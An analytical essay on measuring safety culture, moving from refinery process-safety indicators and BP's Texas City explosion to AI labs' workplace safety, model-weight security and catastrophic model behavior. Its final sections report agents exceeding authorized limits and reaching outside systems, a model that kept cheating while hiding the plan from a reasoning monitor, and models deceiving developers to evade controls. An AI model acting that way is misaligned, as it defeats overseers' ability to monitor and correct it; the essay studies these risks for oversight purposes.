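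A fire or explosion is a Tier 1 event if it causes at least $100,000 of direct damage and a Tier 2 event if it causes at least $2,500, according to Chemical Processing's account of the 2016 edition, which set the $100,000 threshold.

A single corroding pipe can lead to events in all four tiers. Suppose a refinery misses the inspection date for a gasoline line. The site could track that lapse in operating discipline under Tier 4. When an inspector finally measures the pipe, its wall is thinner than the site allows. Nothing has escaped, but the pipe has lost its safety margin, so the finding belongs in Tier 3.

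A month later the pipe drips a few liters of gasoline onto the ground. The leak hurts nobody, damages nothing and is far below the threshold quantity, so it also stays in Tier 3. If the gasoline instead catches fire and causes $40,000 of damage, the site has a Tier 2 event, and if the damage is $150,000, it has a Tier 1 event.

The refinery could have prevented the fire most cheaply at the start of this sequence, but outsiders would hear only about the end of it. Each spring, API collects data on Tier 1 and Tier 2 events from companies that refine oil or make petrochemicals in the United States, but not Tier 3 or Tier 4 figures. There is a case for leaving these out, because sites choose many of their own lower-tier indicators, so the totals would mean little, and a site that had to publish its small failures would have a reason to find fewer of them. But the public figures therefore cover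 only accidents, and the evidence on the state of the barriers stays inside the company.

The definition of an event covers any material, even one that is neither toxic nor flammable, so the release of hot water and steam that killed two workers at Texas City in September 2004 would count. The fatal fall inside a tower there that May would not count, because no material escaped.

### Have serious releases become rarer?

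Companies turn their events into a rate with the same arithmetic as for injuries. Keim gives the formula:

Event rate = number of process safety events × 200,000 ÷ total hours worked

Hours worked are a sensible measure of how many people could trip, but a less suitable measure of how much could leak, which depends more on what a plant contains. A refinery with four events in 4 million hours has a rate of 0.20 per 200,000 hours. If contractors work another million hours with no more events, the rate falls to 0.16, although the plant leaks just as often.

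Changes in the definitions also make it harder to tell whether refineries have fewer serious releases than in 2010. The first edition put fires causing at least $25,000 of damage in Tier 1. The 2016 edition raised the threshold to $100,000, which moved every fire between the two figures into Tier 2 (Chemical Processing). The Tier 1 rate would have fallen even if companies had as many fires as before. Adding the two tiers together avoids this particular problem.

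The 2021 edition changed how companies classify releases and extended the standard to chemical plants that do not process petroleum. It also made severity weighting mandatory, according to the CSB. This is an improvement because, in a plain count, a release just over the Tier 1 threshold counts the same as an explosion that kills 15 people.

A single refinery also has so few events that its rate can change a lot by chance. Texas City had about 4,550 employees and contractors in 2006. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, one event would add about 0.02 to the year's rate. Suppose a refinery of this size averages two Tier 1 events a year, and the events are independent. By chance alone, it would have none in about 14 percent of years and four or more in another 14 percent. Its rate could rise from zero to 0.09 and fall back to zero without any change in the condition of the plant, and a manager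 could receive a bonus for the decrease.

National totals are steadier, but they can still change noticeably by chance. If the industry had 100 events in one year and 80 the next, chance could produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Chance would be a much less plausible explanation for a fall to 50.

Under-reporting probably affects the lower tiers most, because a large explosion is hard to hide but a worker who wipes up a small leak may never mention it. In the 2006 survey by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 47 percent of operators and 61 percent of contractors at Texas City agreed or tended to agree that workers generally did not bother to report minor process-related incidents. A count of small leaks from such a site would be much too low, and it would rise if the site's culture improved and people reported more. Managers who paid bonuses for a low Tier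 3 count would therefore repeat BP's mistake, even though that count is a better indicator than the one BP used.

The indicators still have some use. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) says they help a company understand the state of its plant and notice problems that an injury rate would not reveal, though neither lagging nor leading metrics can predict the future. A refinery that tracks the thickness of its pipes at least has data on the relevant hazard.

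### The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's review after twenty years

*The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the CSB's March 2025 review, reports that companies, trade bodies and regulators have acted on 25 of the agency's 26 Texas City recommendations in ways the CSB accepted. The CSB did not accept the response to its recommendation on indicators until October 2022, more than twelve years after the first edition of Recommended Practice 754.

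Several other changes concern equipment and working conditions. All 15 people who died at Texas City were in or around contractors' trailers near the process units, and API now bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. Its standards also limit working hours and require safer alternatives to venting flammable material into the open air where a vapor cloud could explode.

By the time the Baker Panel's report came out in January 2007, BP had begun sending a board committee quarterly figures on overdue inspections and losses of containment. According to the CSB, BP later began tracking fires and explosions, releases of flammable gas, oil spills, and overdue inspections and tests.

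The review gives no event rates, so it is good evidence that companies adopted new standards but not that they had fewer releases. The most concrete sign of a benefit is a thick-walled control room at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin. One operator was inside it when the refinery exploded in 2018, and he told investigators that the money the refinery had spent was "worth it". The refinery had also moved contractors' trailers off the site years earlier.

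The one recommendation still open may be the most important for measurement. The CSB asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to require a safety review before organizational changes such as mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts. The CSB rates the agency's response as unacceptable. All four tiers record the effects of a budget cut only after a company has made it, although Tier 4 should record them soonest. The cuts at Texas City needed that review before they reached the maintenance department.

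### The Baker Panel's survey

Indicators can show that inspections are late, but not whether workers feel able to say so. The Telos assessment had covered this at Texas City before the explosion. The Baker Panel wanted to survey workers about it at all five of BP's US refineries. It reviewed safety culture questionnaires from various industries, found none that suited process safety, and wrote its own.

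The questionnaire had 65 statements in six categories: reporting, values and commitment to process safety, supervisors' involvement and support, procedures and equipment, workers' professionalism and empowerment, and training. Respondents could choose "agree", "tend to agree", "tend to disagree" or "disagree", or a question mark if they did not know or had no opinion. In May 2006, 7,451 of the refineries' 10,298 employees and contractors (72 percent) answered. Responses were anonymous, and the Panel promised not to report results for any group of fewer than 15 people.

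The Panel considered a result good if more than 80 percent of answers were positive and fewer than 20 percent were negative. It thought BP's managers should pay more attention as negative answers approached or passed 20 percent, and particular attention above 25 percent. These thresholds are stricter than those usually applied to surveys on other subjects, where 60 percent positive answers may look respectable. The Panel argued that it is more serious for workers to think they cannot raise concerns about an explosion than to dislike their boss.

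The thresholds are a judgment, and the Panel said that no percentage could definitively mark a culture as strong or weak. It had good reason to look at negative answers as well as positive ones, because low agreement does not always mean high disagreement. At the Whiting refinery in Indiana, 58 percent of maintenance technicians agreed that operators had the power to act, including by shutting down, if safety devices failed, while 13 percent disagreed and 29 percent did not know or had no opinion.

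The table shows three results for employees whose jobs were likely to expose them to process hazards. Each figure is the percentage who gave the answer that is better for safety.

| Statement | Toledo | Texas City | Carson | Whiting | Cherry Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refinery's culture encourages people to raise process safety concerns (agree) | 67 | 72 | 86 | 87 | 95 |
| Workers do not bother to report minor process-related incidents (disagree) | 56 | 47 | 54 | 62 | 77 |
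| Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety improvement (agree) | 54 | 56 | 80 | 69 | 83 |

The refineries ranked differently on different topics. Carson, in California, was near the top on money and near the bottom on reporting. A single culture score for Carson would have hidden that many of its employees thought small incidents went unreported. Its managers would need to know this before trusting a count of small leaks.

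The results for Texas City may make it look better than it was. BP had kept the whole refinery shut for six months after a hurricane in September 2005, and it restarted each unit only after inspecting the equipment. The managers the Panel interviewed thought this had greatly improved the culture. Even so, when surveyed two months into the restart, Texas City's employees gave fewer positive answers than the five-refinery average on 62 of the 65 items.

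### Who gives the bad news

The differences between jobs at one refinery were as large as the differences between refineries. This table shows the percentage of each group at Texas City that agreed or tended to agree with each of four negative statements, so lower is better.

| Group | Process safety comes second to production | Minor incidents go unreported | Equipment does not get regular maintenance | Training does not make the risks clear |
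|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 46 | 61 | 41 | 39 |
| Maintenance technicians | 37 | 56 | 34 | 42 |
| Operators | 33 | 47 | 33 | 35 |
| Engineers | 11 | 31 | 21 | 20 |
| Maintenance managers | 11 | 38 | 17 | 26 |
| Operations managers | 7 | 29 | 19 | 17 |

The first statement was "In my work group, process safety concerns are secondary to achieving production goals". A third of operators agreed with it, but only 7 percent of operations managers did. If a company surveyed equal numbers of each and pooled the answers, 20 percent would agree, which just reaches the Panel's first threshold, even though the figure for operators alone is well above the second.

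Operators and their managers may be describing different work groups, and both could be right about their own. But operators stand next to the equipment, so their answer about what happens there probably deserves more weight. The results on unreported incidents were less open to dispute, since every group in the table, including managers, was above 25 percent.

The same split appeared at Cherry Point, in Washington State, the refinery with the best results. There, 82 percent of operators rejected the statement about production, but only 49 percent of maintenance technicians and 39 percent of contractors did.

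At Whiting, the most worried group was the full-time health, safety, security and environment staff, which shows that managers and office staff are not always the optimists. Of these specialists, 41 percent thought the process safety programs had too few people, compared with 9 percent of contractors, and 44 percent thought the programs had too little money, compared with 5 percent of contractors. The specialists were presumably in a better position to know. A company that compared only the top and bottom of its hierarchy would have missed this difference.

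### What good and bad answers are worth

The Panel acknowledged that its survey measured perceptions and that some respondents would not have had first-hand knowledge of what they were judging. Nobody had used the questionnaire before, so the Panel had no earlier results to show whether the refineries were improving, and no results from other companies to show whether BP's worst site was typical of the industry.

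The lack of a comparison was still a problem in 2009, two years after the Panel published its questionnaire for anyone to use. Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues surveyed subscribers to a process safety mailing list that year, and the responses indicated that few organizations had used the questionnaire (*The impact of the BP baker report*, 2011). Only 384 of 5,106 subscribers took part, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most, so actual use may have been even lower.

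Positive answers can also come from overconfidence, since workers who are sure that their refinery is safe will give them whether or not it is. The Panel thought that Cherry Point had an excellent culture but was overconfident, which might reduce its sense of vulnerability to process accidents. Its staff resisted advice from BP's head office, including on process safety, because they believed they knew best.

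Toledo had the lowest score on two of the three statements in the first table, and in 2022 a naphtha release and fire at that refinery killed two workers. The CSB cites the accident as a reminder that companies must learn from past failures such as the overfilling of process vessels, which also caused the explosion at Texas City. The accident came 16 years after the survey, and after the refinery had changed owners, and one accident at one of five sites is very weak evidence that the survey can predict accidents.

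### Why the wording matters

The Panel tried to make sure that people answered about process hazards such as explosions. The questionnaire's introduction contrasted leaks, corrosion and excessive pressure with slips, trips and falls, and gave hard hats, goggles and steel-toed shoes as examples of personal safety. It ended, "This survey is about process safety, not personal safety". The questionnaire then gave a page of definitions before the first statement.

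This effort was probably necessary. Hourly workers at Texas City told the Panel's interviewers in early 2006 that they and their managers had paid much more attention to personal safety than to process safety, and they generally seemed to know little about process safety. If the Panel had asked whether the refinery took "safety" seriously, many would have thought of helmets and handrails, which BP had worked hard on, and might have said yes.

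This is consistent with the fear of catastrophe that Telos found, because people can fear an explosion without knowing which equipment prevents one. About two fifths of Texas City's maintenance technicians said their training had not made the process risks clear to them.

One item in the Panel's questionnaire, "I can report hazardous conditions without fear of negative consequences", does not mention process safety, and the questionnaire defined a hazard broadly enough to include a slippery floor. A respondent who had forgotten the introduction could have agreed because nobody minded complaints about slippery floors. Statements that name process safety are less open to this misreading.

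Some questionnaires deliberately combine the two hazards. Lamar University's *Sample Safety Culture Survey Report*, a template for offshore operators, has a category called personal accountability, in which people take responsibility for "process and personal safety, as well as environmental stewardship". Someone who always wears gloves but has never checked a relief valve could reasonably give a middling answer, and so could someone with the opposite habits. A manager who saw only the average could not tell which problem to fix.

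### Surveys that track injuries

General safety questionnaires measure what researchers often call safety climate, meaning how much priority employees think safety gets. Researchers usually test these questionnaires by comparing the answers with injuries. In the study of 12 facilities that Elliott and colleagues mention, for example, survey scores closely followed injury rates. This offers some reassurance to a company that wants to prevent injuries, but a survey that closely follows injuries may be no better than the injury rate at warning of explosions.

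Past injuries also partly influence the safety climate that employees report. A 2010 meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues, which Rodríguez and colleagues cite, found that this influence depended little on how long before the survey the injuries had occurred. The average interval was about 16 months, so employees seem to remember accidents and answer accordingly. This helps survey results match the injury record, but it would not help a survey predict a site's first explosion.

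In Rodríguez and colleagues' survey, 77 percent of respondents who had read the Baker report thought that process safety and personal safety improve together or cannot exist without each other, and 12 percent thought them unrelated. If most respondents are right, a general questionnaire could still be a tolerable measure of both.

These people had an average of 24 years in their jobs or field, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they were reporting a belief, and the comparison of chemical accidents with injury rates at 1,086 facilities found little sign of such a link. Adding the word "process" to a question also takes almost no effort.

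The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* recommends regular assessments and says their results "hold promise as leading indicators". Researchers still need to test whether culture surveys can help predict explosions by comparing survey answers with later leaks and fires at the same sites. They then need to check whether the surveys improve on predictions based on overdue repairs alone.

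Norway's offshore regulator collects much of the data such a comparison requires. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, the regulator's annual risk report includes both workers' survey answers and counts of near misses that exposed people to danger without injuring them. American refineries could similarly combine answers to the Panel's questionnaire with counts of their Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. They would need to pool data from many sites over several years, since a single refinery has too few serious releases for a useful comparison.

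## Workplace safety and information security as targets at an AI lab

A refinery that wants to prevent explosions has to measure something other than minor injuries. AI labs that train frontier models, the most capable of their time, face a similar choice because "safety" could refer to the health of their staff, the security of their computers or the behavior of their models. Before a lab measures its safety culture, it needs to choose a target hazard for the measure to track. Workplace safety and information security are tempting choices because companies of all kinds already measure them.

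### Two dozen injuries a year

Private employers in the United States reported 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). An AI lab might be classified in the information sector, which includes software publishers, or in professional, scientific and technical services. The table multiplies the rates for these and some other sectors by 30 to give the yearly cases at an employer with 3,000 full-time workers.

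| Sector | Cases per 100 full-time workers, 2025 | Cases a year among 3,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation and warehousing | 4.4 | 132 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 75 |
| Information | 0.8 | 24 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 0.7 | 21 |
| Finance and insurance | 0.3 | 9 |

A lab of this size should therefore expect 21 to 24 cases a year. If it averages 24, chance alone will put the count between 15 and 34 in about 19 years out of 20, which corresponds to a rate of 0.5 to 1.1. The rate could halve from one year to the next even if the lab became no safer.

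Even the rate for the whole information sector moves a lot. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it fell from 1.0 in 2023 to 0.7 in 2024. The 2025 figure of 0.8, from a later release, uses a revised classification of industries, so the apparent rise may mean little. The rates also include infections caught at work. Private employers reported 10,800 respiratory illnesses in 2019, 428,700 in 2020 and 17,500 in 2025, so a company's rate could have fallen after the pandemic even if its offices had not improved.

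Labs still have decent reasons to track these injuries. A company owes its staff a safe workplace, the definitions are settled, and a lab can compare itself with its industry. A lab that runs its own server halls or robotics workshops has more to gain from tracking than one with only offices.

But a good score would be almost no evidence about other hazards. California's petroleum refineries had 0.2 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2024, compared with 2.7 for all private industry in the state, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Incidence rate and number of nonfatal occupational injuries by industry, California, 2024*. The refinery figure is imprecise (its relative standard error is 53 percent) and leaves out illnesses, but even twice that rate would be below the national rate for the information sector. This does not mean that a refinery is less likely than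 a software office to have an accident that kills many people.

### People outside the lab's own figures

Most of the physical danger in building frontier AI is at the construction sites of the data centers that train and run the models. The California Department of Industrial Relations reports that in 2024, companies constructing nonresidential buildings in the state had 4.5 injuries per 100 full-time workers, and contractors installing wiring, plumbing and cooling had 2.5. Neither rate is specific to data centers. At these rates, a site with 2,000 full-time workers would have 50 to 90 injuries a year, at least twice as many as among the lab's entire office staff.

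These workers usually have other employers, which keep the injury records, so a lab could double its construction program without adding a case to its own injury rate.

Psychological harm also falls largely on people outside the lab. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI so the company could build a filter for such material. They worked for an outsourcing firm, Sama, and took home less than $2 an hour. The workers Time interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

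US injury statistics do not cover workers in Kenya. They would probably miss much of this harm even in California, because an employer has to record a mental illness only if the worker volunteers a health professional's opinion that work caused it. A lab that wants to measure workplace safety should start by including contractors, as the Baker Panel did in its survey of BP's refineries.

### Long hours as a cause of other failures

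Working conditions can also matter because tired workers can endanger other people. On the day of the Texas City explosion, the operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He usually slept five to six hours a night and felt most rested after seven. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put his sleep debt at 43.5 hours. Three of his colleagues had worked 31, 33 and 37 days without a day off. Long runs of shifts and lost sleep are not injuries, so they could not have raised the refinery's recordable injury rate.

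The hydrocarbons that exploded came from a distillation tower that the operators had overfilled. Liquid flowed into it for three hours while none flowed out. The pressure spiked several times, and each time the operators relieved it without working out why it had risen. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that fatigue likely contributed, since tired people tend to fixate on one symptom and reason slowly about unfamiliar problems. BP had no fatigue policy, and its union contract set minimum weekly hours but no maximum.

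Rested operators might have made the same mistake. The level indicator showed about 8 feet of liquid when there were 158 feet in the tower, a backup alarm failed, and BP had not trained the operators on the danger of overfilling. A supervisor who had left that day for a family emergency phoned in shortly after 1 p.m., and he too suggested a way to relieve the pressure without mentioning that the tower might be too full. Fatigue was probably one of several causes, and the investigators do not claim more than that.

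In October 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that some researchers and executives at leading AI labs were working 80 to 100 hours a week, a range that includes the 84 hours of someone working 12-hour shifts seven days a week. These individual accounts do not show what is typical, and people who choose their own hours may sleep better than shift workers. But AI researchers also make the kind of decision that fatigue impairs, such as judging whether a strange test result comes from a bug in the test or a fault in the model.

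Long hours can make the injury rate look better because the rate counts injuries per 200,000 hours worked. If 3,000 people work 2,000 hours each in a year and have 24 injuries in total, the rate is 24 × 200,000 ÷ 6,000,000 = 0.80. If they work 60-hour weeks, or 3,000 hours a year, and still have 24 injuries, the rate falls to 0.53.

A lab that is worried about fatigue should count the hours and consecutive days its staff work. Asking staff whether they are too tired to work safely is less reliable because, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes, people judge their own fatigue poorly and are reluctant to admit it. Counts for particular teams would be more useful than one for the whole company. If the people who test a model before its release have had no day off in a month, the main concern is the quality of their tests.

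### Whether people speak up

Psychological safety is the belief that one can admit a mistake, ask for help or raise a concern without punishment. Despite its name, it is different from physical safety and from protection from disturbing material, so an office with no accidents and good ergonomics may have very little of it.

A lab's count of small failures, like a refinery's count of small leaks, depends on people's willingness to report them. Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in hospital units in the 1990s and found that the better-led units recorded more errors. She attributed this to nurses in those units being less afraid to report them.

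Because of this effect on reporting, a lab has more reason to include psychological safety than injuries in its culture survey, but people can speak freely without changing anything. Workers at Texas City told the Telos consultants how much they feared a catastrophe, the consultants told the managers, and the refinery exploded two months later. People may also feel safe raising some subjects and not others. An engineer who would happily complain about a broken test might not object to launching a product that the whole company is waiting for.

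### What a thief would get

Information security at an AI lab covers user data, research secrets and protection against tampering. The most dangerous loss would probably be a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it.

The lab's other protections mostly stop working once a model is stolen. While customers use a model on the lab's computers, the lab can filter its answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief can run the model elsewhere, retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and pass on copies that the lab cannot recall.

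Model theft could push catastrophic risk above a regulator's limit. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that regulators could require developers to keep the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons below a limit, such as 1 in 100,000. If a lab had a 1 percent chance of losing a model that could help make such weapons, and the theft then had a 1 percent chance of leading to an attack, theft alone would contribute a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times that limit. These probabilities are invented, but a lab with such a model would need a good argument that its own were much lower.

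The harm from a theft depends on the model. If anyone can already download a model that is almost as capable, the theft adds little to what criminals can do. A thief also needs a lot of expensive hardware to run a large model at scale, though a government could get that hardware more easily. The case for targeting weight theft is therefore strongest at a lab whose models are well ahead of the freely available ones.

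Several proposals for overseeing AI labs treat information security as a separate subject. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Injuries to staff are not among them. The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would require separate audits of models, information security and governance. Wasil and colleagues list security practices and safety culture as different kinds of evidence that a developer could give a regulator.

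### Five levels of security

A lab can be secure against amateur hackers but vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, therefore defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each corresponds to the strongest kind of attack that a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
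|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in a routine operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

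These levels are a better target than the number of past thefts. An explosion at a refinery is obvious, but a theft of model weights can go unnoticed because the lab still has its own copy. Suppose one lab has a 10 percent chance of a theft each year and notices one theft in five, while another has a 2 percent chance and notices every theft. Both have a 2 percent chance of a known theft in any year, although the first is five times as likely to have its weights stolen.

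Assessors have to judge a lab's security level because they cannot measure it directly. RAND identified about 38 ways to attack a lab's model weights, including hacking, bribery and break-ins. Assessors must decide how well the lab would withstand each of them, and a capable attacker could succeed with just one that the lab overlooked.

### Training certificates and phishing tests

Because security levels are hard to assess, companies often report numbers that are easier to collect. Two common ones are the share of staff who have completed security training and the share who click a link in a simulated phishing email, a test message that imitates an attempt to steal passwords. Like the injury rate in workplace safety, these measures supply plenty of data, and managers can improve them fairly quickly.

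The Texas City refinery's experience suggests that training records can be an unreliable measure. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, records for 2003 and 2004 showed that 100 percent of operator appraisals had taken place, but a 2004 audit found that only 25 percent of operators in the isomerization unit received one each year. The refinery had also moved much of its training onto computers to save money. These courses were useful for record keeping but did not adequately test what workers knew.

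Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). Employees who had recently completed their annual security training were no less likely to fall for the emails. Extra training for people who clicked reduced the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

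The click rate also depended heavily on the email. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on one about their Outlook password, while about 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. A security team can therefore improve its score by sending a less tempting email.

Even an accurate click rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Suppose 50 people at a lab can reach the weights, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of falling for a particular email. The attacker has a 64 percent chance of fooling at least one of them (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If training halves the click rate, the chance is still about 40 percent. If the lab instead limits access to 10 people, the chance falls to 18 percent at the original click rate. Physical security keys, which make a stolen password useless by itself, might reduce the risk more than either measure.

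Some routine measures help predict ordinary breaches. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues used signs visible from outside an organization, such as misconfigured servers and malicious traffic from its network, to forecast publicly reported incidents. Their method flagged about 90 percent of the organizations that later had an incident and about 10 percent of those that did not.

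This result is impressive, but less useful for judging a single company than it sounds. If 10 of 1,000 organizations will have an incident, the method flags 9 of them along with 99 others, so only 8 percent of its warnings are correct. The forecasts also concern incidents that became public, so they provide little evidence about a state agency that targets one lab for a year and leaves without drawing attention.

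A more direct test is to hire skilled attackers to try to steal a decoy file from the systems that hold the weights, and to record how far they get and how long the staff take to notice. This checks whether the barriers work, which is also why HSE preferred measuring how well safety equipment performed to counting inspections.

BP would have benefited from a test like this. BP's Texas City refinery had a computer program to record when a unit ran outside its safe limits, and the refinery's managers told BP's group managers it was an important control. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, nobody had activated the feature that reported such cases to operations managers, and the program had no limit for the liquid level in the tower that overflowed. An AI lab could similarly log every access to its model weights without anyone reading the logs.

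Outside auditors would reduce the temptation to choose flattering measures. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to set their own criteria instead of only checking the company's. They also propose four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

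Even an excellent security score doesn't measure what a model does when the lab or its customers use it. A lab could prevent every theft and still sell access to a model that helps people cause a disaster. Attacks can also come from inside a lab, as incidents in 2026 showed when labs' own AI agents reached outside systems.

### Safety and security at nuclear sites

Nuclear plants have to prevent both accidents and deliberate attacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-affiliated body that promotes nuclear safety, assesses safety culture, which concerns accidents such as a reactor meltdown, separately from security culture, which concerns theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts.

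Workplace safety and information security both require managers who pay for maintenance and workers who follow procedures and report anything odd. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that the site had left important security equipment broken, including a camera out of service for about six months, and that guards had become used to false alarms. Safety inspectors would recognize these problems, since a plant that doesn't repair its cameras may not repair its gauges either.

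Workplace safety and information security can also conflict. Doors should let everyone out quickly in a fire, but security doors are meant to slow people down. The conflict over information is harder to solve. Safety improves when people who find a fault tell everyone who might have the same one, but telling everyone about a security weakness helps intruders, so security staff share such details only with those who need to know.

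A researcher at an AI lab who finds that a model gives dangerous help, or that too many people can copy its weights, has information that colleagues, the board and perhaps other labs ought to have, but that a thief or a terrorist would also want. If the lab punishes leaks severely and leaves the rules vague, the researcher may decide it is safest to tell nobody.

In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, reportedly because it believed that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual. That may have been a sensible judgment about this hacker, but it left other labs without a public account of the breach to learn from for more than a year.

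Nuclear sites partly resolve the conflict between secrecy and reporting by giving staff a confidential way to report problems to people with the necessary clearance. A lab could do the same, and ask its staff whether they know whom they may tell. It should report the answers separately from its security results. If it averaged the two, tighter secrecy could discourage reporting without changing the average, because a higher security score could offset a lower reporting score.

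## Catastrophic model behavior as the target

A lab can have no injuries and no thefts and still build a model that kills people. Catastrophic model behavior means anything an AI model does, on its own or for a user, that causes or could cause mass casualties, very large damage or loss of control over the model. It is an AI lab's closest equivalent to a refinery explosion. Such behavior is rare, so a lab that wants to know whether the risk is growing has to count smaller events, and it can pick the wrong ones, as BP did.

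### What the law counts

California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

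- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the category is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Loss of control over a model and unauthorized access to its weights count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The category also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lab could lose control of a model for a month and have nothing to report if the model hurt nobody and didn't deceive its developer.

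The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could do to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. According to a summary by Georgetown University's CSET, developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can comply.

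Developers who sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* agree to analyze at least four risks, which Kris Yotam's wiki page on it lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

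AI labs also have their own lists. The table compares the two legal documents with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tracks.

| Hazard | SB 53 | EU code | OpenAI's framework (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same four | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | If the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes |
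| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Partly, through AI that improves itself |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach | A matter for security controls, not a tracked risk |

All three cover misuse and at least some of what a model might do by itself. They differ most on manipulation, which is hard to tie to a single accident.

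SB 53 also leaves out harm that builds up one person at a time. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI in November 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the claims are true, the harm is grave and a lab should measure it, but separately from catastrophic behavior, because a chatbot that treats distressed teenagers well may still help someone make a weapon.

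These definitions reasonably describe what to prevent, but they would make poor indicators. A lab that counted only critical safety incidents would probably record zero every year and learn as little from that as a refinery learns from ten years without an explosion.

### What would count as a leak

Refineries count losses of containment because the barriers that stop leaks also help stop explosions. The nearest equivalent at a lab is a model acting outside its authorized limits. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, might enter a system it has no permission to use. A chatbot might give dangerous help that its safeguards should have blocked. Labs should count either event even if nobody is harmed.

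The ladder below follows the refinery tiers loosely, with the worst events at level 1.

| Level | Event | A model acting on its own | A model in a user's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm | An agent breaks into another company | Someone carries out an attack with a model's help |
| 2 | Breach of limits without serious harm | An agent reaches the internet during a test that forbids it | A customer gets detailed help with a weapon but never uses it |
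| 3 | Blocked attempt or failed check | An agent tries to reach the internet and the barrier holds | A hired tester gets past the filter |
| 4 | Overdue check | Nobody has reviewed last week's alerts | The lab has updated the model but not retested the filter |

The comparison with a refinery is imperfect because agents, unlike gasoline, can search for weak points and, if they can exchange messages, show each other where to find them. A lab may therefore go from a few breaches to hundreds very quickly, so a low count at level 2 is less reassuring than a low count of small leaks at a refinery.

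Severity is also harder to grade. Engineers can sort leaks by weight and toxicity, but labs have no agreed unit for how far a model went outside its limits, and the same breach is more dangerous when the model is more capable. Labs also have no obvious substitute for hours worked when calculating rates. OpenAI has found that agents were more likely to break the rules the longer they worked on a task, so a rate per task would rise if a lab simply gave its agents more time.

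The most serious difference is that a model can learn to avoid the measurement. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described an experiment in which they penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A lab that trains its models to produce fewer level 2 events may therefore reduce only the events it can detect.

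### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

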